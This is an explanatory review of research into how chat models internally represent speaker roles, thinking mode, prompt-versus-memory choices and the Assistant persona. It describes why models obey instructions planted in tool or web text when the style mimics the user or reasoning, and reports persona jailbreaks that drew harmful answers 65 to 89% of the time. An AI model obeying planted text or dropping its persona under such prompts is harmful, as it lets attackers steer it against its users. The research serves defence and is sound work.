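| User | The person's messages | Obey, within the developer's limits |
| Reasoning | The model's own working | Trust and build on |
| Assistant | The model's answers | Treat as its own earlier statements |
| Tool | Web pages, files and program output | Use as information, never obey |

In 2020, people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves to get an answer rather than a continuation of their text. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced these labels with tags that the software inserts. A user who types a copy of a tag normally produces ordinary characters rather than an actual tag. Only the developer should therefore be able to set a tag, and it should change how the model treats every token that follows.

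### A probe that can learn only the tag

A probe's accuracy on real conversations wouldn't show whether a model represents role tags internally, because the tag and the writing style always go together in such conversations. Text in user tags tends to be questions, while text in reasoning tags contains phrases like "The user wants", so a probe could identify every role from style alone.

Ye and colleagues removed this confound by wrapping each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in the tags of every role, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model. Each passage appeared equally often under every tag, so its wording could not indicate the role. They also had to control for position, because many models put reasoning inside the assistant's turn, where it always precedes the final answer. They filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and added matching filler before the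 other roles.

They then trained a linear probe on the state of each token in the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. For each token, the probe computes

*P*(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

where *h* is the token's state and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's *reasoning score*, and the other roles have scores of the same kind. The scores for one token always add up to 100%.

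### Style outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned and answered. They ran the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Tags | Reasoning text | User text | Assistant text |
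|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything tagged as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags made almost no difference, although the probe had learned only the effect of tags. In the last row, the reasoning text was labelled as the user's, but its average user score was only 2%.

To see whether this held more widely, the researchers wrapped 200 conversations with real users in tool tags. Each model wrote its own answers, so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. The table shows the scores for the user's text.

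| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags raised the tool score by 6 to 15 percentage points, but the text still looked mostly like the user's. If the tags determined the reading, the tool score would be near 100%. Assistant text was even less affected, with assistant scores of 85 to 98% inside tool tags.

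Position matters for the system role as style does for the other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the stream had a system score close to 100%. A correctly tagged system message moved to the 100th token scored about 5%.

### One feature or an overlap

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style affect the same internal feature, and that style affects it more strongly. Their probe was trained on web text and has to assign a role to every token, even in unfamiliar text, so its labels on chat could be meaningless. But a failing probe should give noise, or the same role everywhere. Because this one sorted untagged text into the correct roles, tags and style must have something in common inside the model.

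The researchers' own validity check is less convincing. They accepted a probe only if it could identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Since style alone produces nearly the same scores, a probe unaffected by tags in chat text would have passed too.

The results also don't show that tags and style share a single feature. Suppose a reasoning tag moves the state by 1 unit along the direction that the probe measures, and reasoning style moves it by 20 units in total, with a component of 2 units along that direction. The probe will then give untagged text in a reasoning style a higher score than neutral text with a real reasoning tag. But the style also moves the state by √(20² − 2²) ≈ 19.9 units in directions that the probe doesn't measure, so later layers could easily distinguish the two. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues describe the shared feature more cautiously, as overlapping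 linear projections.

A better test would be to train a second probe on chat text with shuffled tags, so that every question and piece of reasoning appears under every tag. If that probe could recover the true tag, the model would still be storing the tag separately from the style. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

In all four models, style outweighed the tags from the early layers onwards, with wrongly tagged text scoring close to correctly tagged text throughout. The size of the effect is less certain. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found the same pattern, but measured the effect of style at about 87% at layer 8 and only about 67% at layer 12, the layer used in the original paper. gpt-oss-20b may also be an unusually clear case. In an online account of their work, Ye and colleagues note that every model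 they tried separated user from assistant text well, but that fewer had a clear linear direction for reasoning.

### Tags still change what models do

If style had completely replaced the tags, moving an instruction from one role to another would not change the answer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They compared how often a model followed a requirement when it was in the system message and the conflicting one came from the user with how often it did so when both came from the user.

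Using the system role made gpt-oss-20b follow the requirement 20 percentage points more often and Gemma-4-31B 45 points more often, but it made Llama 3.1 8B follow it 29 points less often. The rate barely changed for Gemma-3-27B, which has no separate system tag. The tag therefore affects what gpt-oss-20b does, even though that model's role scores depend mostly on style.

The model may store the speaker's role on the tag tokens, which the role probes leave out. It could then retrieve the role through attention at later tokens, without keeping a copy on every word of the message. The best evidence for this comes from comparing a model before and after chat training.

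### What chat training adds at the turn markers

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A *crosscoder* is similar to an SAE, but it learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature *j* has a single activation *f*ⱼ and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's state:

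base state ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base)

chat state ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat)

If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. But the usual training penalises the length of the directions, so it can shrink a base direction to zero even if the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues largely removed this problem by keeping a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalising length.

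Forty percent of the remaining chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where a turn starts and ends. Others responded to content, such as a false statement by the user or a question about the model's own feelings.

To test how much the template tokens matter, the researchers then ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's states, except at template tokens, where they used the chat model's own states. They had earlier halved the difference between the two models over the first few tokens of an answer by adding the most chat-specific half of 3,176 features at every token. Using the chat model's states at template tokens alone brought the output at least as close to the normal chat model's. A few positions therefore account for much of the model's chat behaviour, but many features are involved. The study covered one middle layer of a small model, and a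 crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a feature or repurposed an existing one.

Training can also make a behaviour depend on a role tag, and later training can weaken that dependence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain the model OLMo-3 32B was about the next token when reading its own text and text by other models. The base model was similarly uncertain about both. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, it was more certain about its own text, but only inside the assistant's turn, so the role tag seems to have gated the effect. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it was also more certain about its own text in the user's turn and without any tags.

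The assistant's preferences can also affect what the model predicts the user will say, so the user and assistant roles are not cleanly separate modes. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tests this with a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task. The message stops just before the result. Base models gave the two results roughly equal probability, while most chat models gave a higher probability to the one that led to the harmless task, about 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B. In OLMo 3.1, the bias also appeared at the DPO stage.

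Even when a model marks the speaker internally, it may not be able to report who spoke. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models for an internal mark on their own messages and asked them who had written each message. Seven had the mark and recognised their own messages, six had it but did not recognise them, and twelve had neither. The mark is therefore not sufficient for recognition, but it may be necessary, since no model recognised its messages without it.

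### Changing the role direction

Measured role confusion predicts whether a model will obey instructions planted in text that should have no authority. Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended this result to newer Qwen and Gemma models in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, but they found that a measure of how far attention had moved away from the user's task was a better predictor. Role confusion may therefore accompany the cause of this obedience rather than being the cause.

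Mogford tried to settle this by steering gpt-oss-20b on 16 harmful requests, each worded two ways. The model complied 75% of the time with one wording and 25% with the other. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score but hardly affected compliance. However, the steering was too weak to show whether the direction has a causal role, because even a control direction built from the difference between compliance and refusal lowered the 75% to only 62% at most.

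Copying in the whole internal state from the less effective wording reduced compliance from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. About 95% of the difference between the two wordings lay outside the probe's role directions. This is consistent with the idea that the probe detects only a small part of how style changes the state.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions measure the role feature but are not the vector that causes the behaviour, and that some early steering successes had not proved robust. The paper's causal argument relies instead on an experiment that keeps an instruction fixed and varies only its apparent source. The role score and the obedience rate changed together, and the author argues that anything that links them would itself be part of the perceived role.

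This argument requires the apparent source to affect obedience only through the perceived role. Ye and colleagues found that the stated source still predicted obedience after they accounted for the user score. Either the source also affects obedience in another way, or the probe measures the perceived role imperfectly. The experiment is good evidence that cues about the speaker affect obedience, but it doesn't show that they act through the direction the probe found.

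Other directions related to roles do control behaviour. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They computed a direction by subtracting the average state at the start of the assistant's reflections from the average at the start of the user's. They asked the model to write a request for help and steered it along this direction at layer 11. The push was 30% of the state's length, similar in size to the push on a single neuron that switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese.

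Steering along the direction raised the average rating for how much the text resembled a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering the other way lowered it to 1.05, so the direction passes the control test both ways. Strong steering also exaggerated the role. The share of the model's predictions that a user would give up on a conversation early rose from 48% to 67%, and many of these came at the first turn. The scale measures brevity, informality and how much information the writer gives at once, so the direction may control a style of writing rather than the model's representation of the speaker. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes SAE features in an early layer that concern who will speak next. Steering with some of them brings in the Assistant, the model's default character.

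A direction that accurately predicts the outcome of a role conflict may still be a poor way to change it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted with 97% accuracy whether Llama 3.1 8B would follow the system or the user, using the model's state before it answered. Predictions from information about the prompt alone, such as the type of requirement, were 80% accurate. For four types of conflict, the model followed the system in 13% of coherent answers without steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 16%, while steering along the average of four weaker probes raised it to 53%.

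### Keeping roles apart by design

*The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 conference paper, found that models fine-tuned to respect roles can learn shortcuts based on position instead of using the role tags. Real system messages come first, so a model can learn to obey whatever comes first and still do well in training.

Other researchers have changed how the text enters the model, so that the role affects every token and not just the tags. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the model adds a learned role vector to each token's initial vector:

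*E*(final) = *E*(token) + *E*(role)

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines these vectors with new tags for five levels of authority. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2026) rotates the initial vectors of all tokens that are data rather than instructions, which adds no parameters. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter-turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which has the same length but a different direction. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better, performed no worse, and were more resistant to planted instructions.

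An attacker can't write a role vector or a rotation into a web page, but the model still has to learn to use this signal. In ordinary training data, style and role nearly always agree, so the model can rely on style and ignore the new signal. Training examples in which style and role disagree would make this shortcut fail. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. In their online account, they suspect that current commercial models have mostly learned to recognise more attacks, and that some have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning.

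## Thinking mode, and answering from the prompt or from memory

Chat tags can also set how a model works on a problem. In a *hybrid* model, a few tokens determine whether it reasons at length before answering or answers directly. A user can also tell the model in plain words whether to rely on the prompt or on its stored knowledge when the two conflict. Inside the model, the thinking setting behaves more like a continuous scale than a two-way switch, and a single direction for choosing between prompt and memory works only when the two disagree.

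### A switch made of four tokens

The Qwen3 models use the same weights in thinking and non-thinking modes. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block, which the previous section treated as the reasoning role, and then gives its answer. In non-thinking mode, the chat template inserts an empty block, made up of an opening marker, a blank line, a closing marker and another blank line, so the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.

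Other models offer more than two settings. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six hybrid models, including one with three levels of effort and one with a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Turning thinking off has very different effects across these models. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B went from 13,500 tokens per answer to 915, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 51.5% to 27.0%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 16,400 tokens to 5,500, which is still very long for a direct answer, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 40.9% to 42.4%.

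### Reasoning that leaks into direct answers

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. The paper also counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and found none in the older model's answers.

| Test | Tokens per answer, older model | Tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B not thinking | Total reflective words, not thinking | Total reflective words, thinking |
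|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (school maths) | 703 | 958 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 1,729 | 4,062 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 775 | 1,365 | 616 | 66,152 |

The empty block removes about 99% of the reflective words, so the control largely works. But the answers are still 36 to 135% longer than the older model's. Some of this difference may come from ability, because Qwen3-8B solved 24% of the AIME problems without thinking, compared with 7% for the older model.

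The researchers therefore also trained versions of a single base model on different data. On MATH500, the version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and never used a reflective word. The hybrid version in non-thinking mode averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflective words in total. On AIME 2024, the hybrid version in the same mode averaged 854 tokens and used one reflective word, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the test. The researchers reduced the leak by using more direct answers, taking the examples for the two modes from different questions, and teaching reasoning before mixing the modes.

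Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, built a switch into the architecture instead. They gave every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and the control token selects one set for the whole answer. The modes share the attention parts. On AIME 2024, a Qwen3-4B model with this design averaged 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflective words per non-thinking answer, compared with 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflective words for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The separation also raised accuracy from 35% to 45%.

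The length of an answer and its number of reflective words, such as "wait", don't always change together. On this test, the released Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens per non-thinking answer but only 0.17 reflective words, so counting those words would miss most of the thinking behaviour that leaks into its non-thinking mode.

### Measuring the shift towards thinking

Training can move a model towards thinking mode even when every training prompt contains the empty block. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems in non-thinking mode, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its reflective words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13.0. The original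 model scored 0.74 in thinking mode, so it may already have had the skills behind this gain, though the training could also have taught it new ones.

To find out, the researchers computed a *think direction*. They took a fixed set of the original model's non-thinking answers and had the model read them twice, once after each kind of prompt. At the middle layer,

*v* = (average state after the thinking prompt) − (average state after the non-thinking prompt)

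The text is the same in both runs, so the difference can come only from the prompt. If the texts differed, the direction might reflect something else. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), for example, the probes for reasoning type turned out to detect the format of the task.

The trained model then read the same answers after the non-thinking prompt. If δ is the difference between its average state and the original model's, the shift towards thinking is

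α = (δ · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)

A shift of 0 means no movement along the think direction, and a shift of 1 is as large as the full difference between the modes. The shift reached 0.56 in the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.40 in the 4-billion one and 0.21 in the smallest.

Training also moved the state in other directions. If *v* is (10, 0), the change in the largest model corresponds to δ = (5.6, 5.8). This gives α = 56/100 = 0.56, but the movement at right angles to *v* (5.8) is slightly larger than the movement along it (5.6), so we can't tell from the shift alone how much of the new accuracy comes from thinking mode.

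The clearest sign that the training had drawn on thinking mode came when Zhu and colleagues multiplied the training's changes to the weights by up to five. Accuracy peaked at 0.72, at a factor of three, just below the original model's score in thinking mode. At that factor, about half of the answers also contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open. Across all the models altered this way, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in real thinking mode.

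The reward depends only on the final answer, but it may still indirectly favour thinking. The training method samples five answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Within these groups, the correct answers were slightly more like thinking-mode text than the wrong ones. One training step on such data raised α by 0.0075, while a step with the scores shuffled within each group lowered it by 0.0022. Over many steps, a small bias like this could produce a large shift.

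### Adding the direction without training

Zhu and colleagues also steered the original 8-billion-parameter model at layer 18 of 36, with the empty block still in its prompt. For this experiment, they computed the direction from the model's own answers in each mode, so it also reflects differences in the text of those answers. A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the modes, so the change is of natural size, unlike the overlong steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

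| Strength | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 2,800 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 3,600 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 6,200 | 12.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 9,200 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 15,800 | 81.2 |

A single direction at one layer more than tripled the model's accuracy without any training. The figure of 0.60 may be too low, because 24% of the answers at full strength reached the 32,768-token limit before they finished.

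At half strength, the steered model used as many reflective words as the trained one, about 12 per answer, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. It matched the trained model's accuracy only at a strength of about 0.75, where it used more than twice as many reflective words. The direction therefore reproduces the style of thinking more readily than the gain in accuracy, so training must have changed something else that makes the reasoning more productive.

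With one answer per problem, the gap at half strength is only about 13 problems out of 90. But *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026), an earlier study of three models, found the same pattern. For each point of accuracy gained, steering added 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflective words as training did. At the best strength for each model, steering recovered 92 to 110% of the accuracy gained by the best trained version.

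### How much of the gain one direction carries

Steering doesn't show how much the trained model depends on the direction. Zhu and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts of the internal state between the original and trained models. While one model wrote an answer, the other read the same tokens, and at every layer except the last the researchers replaced

*h* with *h* + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

where *h* is the writer's state, *h*′ is the reader's, and the columns of *Q* are the directions to exchange. Everything outside those directions stays the same. The think direction (the version computed from identical text) was one of eight. The other seven captured the largest remaining differences between the two modes.

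In this test, training had raised accuracy from 0.189 to 0.411. The table shows how much of that gain the trained model lost when it was given the original model's values, and how much the original model gained when it was given the trained model's values.

| Directions exchanged | Gain removed | Gain transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Think direction alone | 22% | Not tested |
| Eight think-related directions | 75% | 50% |
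| Eight directions of greatest overall variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

Most of the gain depends on a compact feature, just eight directions in a state with 4,096 dimensions. But one direction isn't enough to account for it. Exchanging the think direction alone reduced the gain by 9 answers out of 180, no more than exchanging eight directions chosen only for their overall variation.

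Liu and Honavar attribute much more to a single direction. They measured how far training had moved each model's state along it and subtracted that amount at one layer. This removed 54.5% of the accuracy gain on average across nine trained versions. The subtraction also made the models repeat themselves more, but general damage can't explain the whole effect, because in two versions that training had made worse, the state had moved away from thinking, and reversing that raised accuracy.

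The two methods differ in ways that could explain the gap between 22% and 54.5%. Liu and Honavar computed their direction from the models' own answers, so it includes differences in the text. They also subtracted a fixed amount, while Zhu and colleagues inserted the original model's value on the same tokens. If the trained model has just written "wait", that word may push the original model's state towards thinking too, so inserting the original model's value would leave this part of the shift in place. Running both methods with the same direction on the same model would show how much this difference matters.

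### Where the model reads the setting

The previous section suggested that models may keep the speaker's role on the tag tokens and retrieve it through attention. Thinking mode appears to work the same way. Zhu and colleagues stopped the answer from attending to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most (58 of 1,152 in the largest model). On fixed text, this moved the original model's state 78% of the way to thinking mode. Doing the same in an equal number of random heads moved it only 3% of the way.

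These heads also carry much of the change from training. When the researchers copied the output of one head in layer 18 from the trained model into the original, this reproduced 44% of the shift at a later layer. This shows that training acted on the components that normally read the setting. The 44% isn't the head's share of the mechanism, because the effects of different heads don't simply add up.

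The setting has by far its largest effect on the first token of the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are, was 17 to 20 between the two modes' predictions for that token, but only 0.02 to 0.03 for later tokens in the same text. Over 2,000 tokens these small differences add up to between 40 and 60, so the mode also depends on many small changes to later predictions.

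### Following the prompt or memory

If a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital, a model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Paris" from memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an added instruction to answer either only from the prompt or only from memory. They counted an example as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

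In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for one direction at layer 16 that held the choice. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and replaced the state *h* from one with

*h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + (*u* · *h*′)*u*

where *h*′ is the state from the other prompt and *u* is a vector of length 1. This exchanges a single number, the projection on *u*. They adjusted *u* until the exchange reversed the answer as reliably as possible.

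The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the projection by hand, to 6 to make the model answer from the prompt and to −6 to make it answer from memory. The trained model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat model, which had not had this training. That model got 73% right, well above its score with written instructions. The training therefore probably used a feature that already existed.

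The two instructions produced clearly different projections in versions of the model that did the task well, but not in those that did it badly. The correlation between this separation and performance was 0.908. This correlation doesn't show that poor separation causes the failures, since a model that can't interpret the instruction has no choice between prompt and memory to represent.

There is also some evidence of gating. Layers 12 to 16 bring in the instruction, but the answer from the prompt becomes likely only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 loads one answer or the other depending on the setting. If so, the direction selects between two sources rather than promoting particular words.

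Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested whether one direction was enough when the prompt and memory agree, or when each supplies part of the answer. The projections for these cases overlapped and averaged close to zero. This could happen if the projection is the prompt's influence minus memory's, because strong support from both (3 − 3) and no support from either (0 − 0) would then both give zero.

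Islam and colleagues therefore used two perpendicular directions, one for each source. In 86 to 96% of cases, steering with equal weights on both directions gave the same answer as instructing the model to consider both sources. In tasks where the model had to rely on supplied documents, adjusting both weights reduced the number of answers with unsupported claims from 243 to 193 out of 450. The 2024 direction seems to represent the outcome of a conflict, while the model also represents how much each source contributes.

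Individual attention heads are less reliable controls. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that promoted the prompt's answer and heads that promoted the remembered answer could swap roles when the conflict changed slightly.

### What happens between the two settings

Intermediate values of the think direction give intermediate behaviour, at least on average. The same averages could arise if every answer were either fully in thinking mode or fully out of it, and steering changed only the proportions. The half-strength results don't fit such a mixture well. Thinking answers average about 17,000 tokens and 125 reflective words, so they would have to make up about 24% of the mixture to explain the length but only 9% to explain the reflective words. Many individual answers are therefore probably intermediate, although the full distribution would be better evidence.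 By contrast, Liu's Chinese neuron had no effect on the output language until the push passed a threshold.

The answer is less clear for prompt and memory, because Minder and colleagues report results for only two values per model. A one-word answer also can't be halfway between "London" and "Paris", so any intermediate behaviour would have to appear in the probabilities. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a formula for how steering changes such probabilities. For a fixed prompt, it reduces to

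log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *am*

where *p* is the probability of one behaviour rather than the other, *m* is the steering strength, *a* is the effect of each unit of steering, and *b* is the starting preference. The study fitted the formula to models that were taking on personas, where it predicted the combined effect of steering and examples in the prompt well.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A model that always picks the more probable answer would switch answers only once, at zero, even though the internal value and the probabilities vary continuously. A long piece of reasoning involves many such choices, such as whether to check a step, so its character can change gradually. Researchers could test whether the prompt-or-memory direction follows this curve by setting it to several values between −6 and 6 and recording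 the probabilities of both answers.

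## The Assistant persona and drift away from it

A chat model normally answers as the Assistant, the helpful character its developers train it to play, but it can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. The character, or persona, affects the tone and opinions of the model's answers and whether it agrees to a harmful request. A single direction in the residual stream roughly measures how close a model is to the Assistant, and shifting the model's activations along it moves the model into or out of that character. It is less clear that models gradually move along this direction over a long conversation, as the term *persona drift* implies.

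### Turning characters into vectors

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They combined each prompt with 240 questions whose answers should depend on character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role, and they collected another 1,200 from each model's default character.

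A separate language model classified each answer as fully in character, partly in character (the answering model still called itself an AI) or not in character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer state over all tokens of the fully in-character answers, and separately over all tokens of the partly in-character ones. They dropped any average based on fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 *role vectors* per model.

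*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. If *x*ⱼ is role vector *j* minus the average of all role vectors, the first component is the vector *u* of length 1 that maximises

Σ (*u* · *x*ⱼ)²

Each later component maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. For example, if there were only four roles, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the first component would be the horizontal direction, which accounts for 36 of the total of 40, or 90% of the variation.

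The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. On ordinary chat answers, these components accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in the models' states. Most of the rest probably concerns content and grammar.

### The component that the models share

Each model has its own internal space, so directions from different models can't be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead compared where the roles fell along each component. For the first component, these positions correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bohemian, bard and ghost at the other. Agreement was weaker for later components. Positions on the second still correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but those on the third were almost uncorrelated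 between Gemma and the other two models.

With each component scaled from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. The main difference between characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, at every layer:

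*v* = (average state in default answers) − (average of the fully in-character role vectors)

At the middle layer, the direction found by subtraction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. Unrelated directions in such large spaces have a similarity close to zero. The researchers recommend the subtraction for other models because the first component may not always separate the Assistant from other personas.

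### A character or a style of writing

The role vectors are averages over whole answers, so they reflect style as well as role. A ghost's answers, for example, differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and rhythm. Ye and colleagues' role probes had the same problem, responding more to the style of a text than to its tag.

A comparison with a base model doesn't remove this doubt. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the answers that the chat version had written, and repeated the analysis. The first components of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and their vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99. But both models processed the same text, so the result shows that they represent that text in similar ways, not that the base model would use this component to select a character.

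Steering gives better evidence that the axis comes partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to the states of two base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led the base models to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that chat training later added associations such as being an AI.

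### Pushing a model out of character

Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, for steering the chat models. A model usually plays these roles while still calling itself an AI. When they told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code".

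All three models took on new identities more often when pushed this way. Qwen tended to take on human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama took on both about equally. The axis therefore affects how readily a model stops being the Assistant, but it doesn't specify which character replaces it.

The researchers also used 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. Each gave the model a character to play who would be willing to help. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the rate substantially, with the model often giving a harmless answer instead of refusing. Steering the other way raised the rate slightly. The axis therefore passes the control test in both directions. It also passes the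 breadth test, since the jailbreaks covered 44 categories of harm.

### Conversations that move away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user to test whether models leave the Assistant persona without a jailbreak. For each of four domains, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user and tracked the average projection on the axis at each turn.

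The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, including the model's own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Anthropic, where some of the researchers are based, says in its summary of the work that the models drifted steadily.

A model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, although the word "drift" suggests that it carries over from turn to turn and slowly slips. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next answer. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the position (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous answer.

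The low figure for the change adds little, because the change also depends on the previous position, which the latest message doesn't record. But a steady decline could occur even in a model with no memory of its earlier position. If each message alone set the projection, a user's increasingly personal messages could set it to 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the trend would come from the user. In these conversations the simulated user also reacted to the model's answers, so the user and the model could each have pushed the other further.

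One case study shows that a model's position can reverse quickly. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped at once. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the Assistant's usual range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but at that point it refused a request about fake passports in half of the attempts. It complied in the other half, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

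Models may also differ in how they leave the Assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* identifies two SAE features in an early layer of Gemma 3 4B that are part of what it calls *Immersive Simulation Mode*, in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one. One of them was active in 4.3% of default answers, in 45 to 100% of answers with an assigned persona, and in every story. It was also active in 23% of default answers to users who expressed stress, and some of these answers had theatrical wording or stage directions. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns, so "drift" describes Llama's behaviour better than Gemma's.

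### The same question after different histories

A cleaner test of drift is to ask the same question after different histories. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, did this with 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied a session's history at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how Assistant-like they were, and

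gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

One question was about the model's favourite programming language. Saying it has no preferences earns 3 points, and choosing Python earns 0. A large gap therefore means the model has become more personal, which isn't necessarily harmful.

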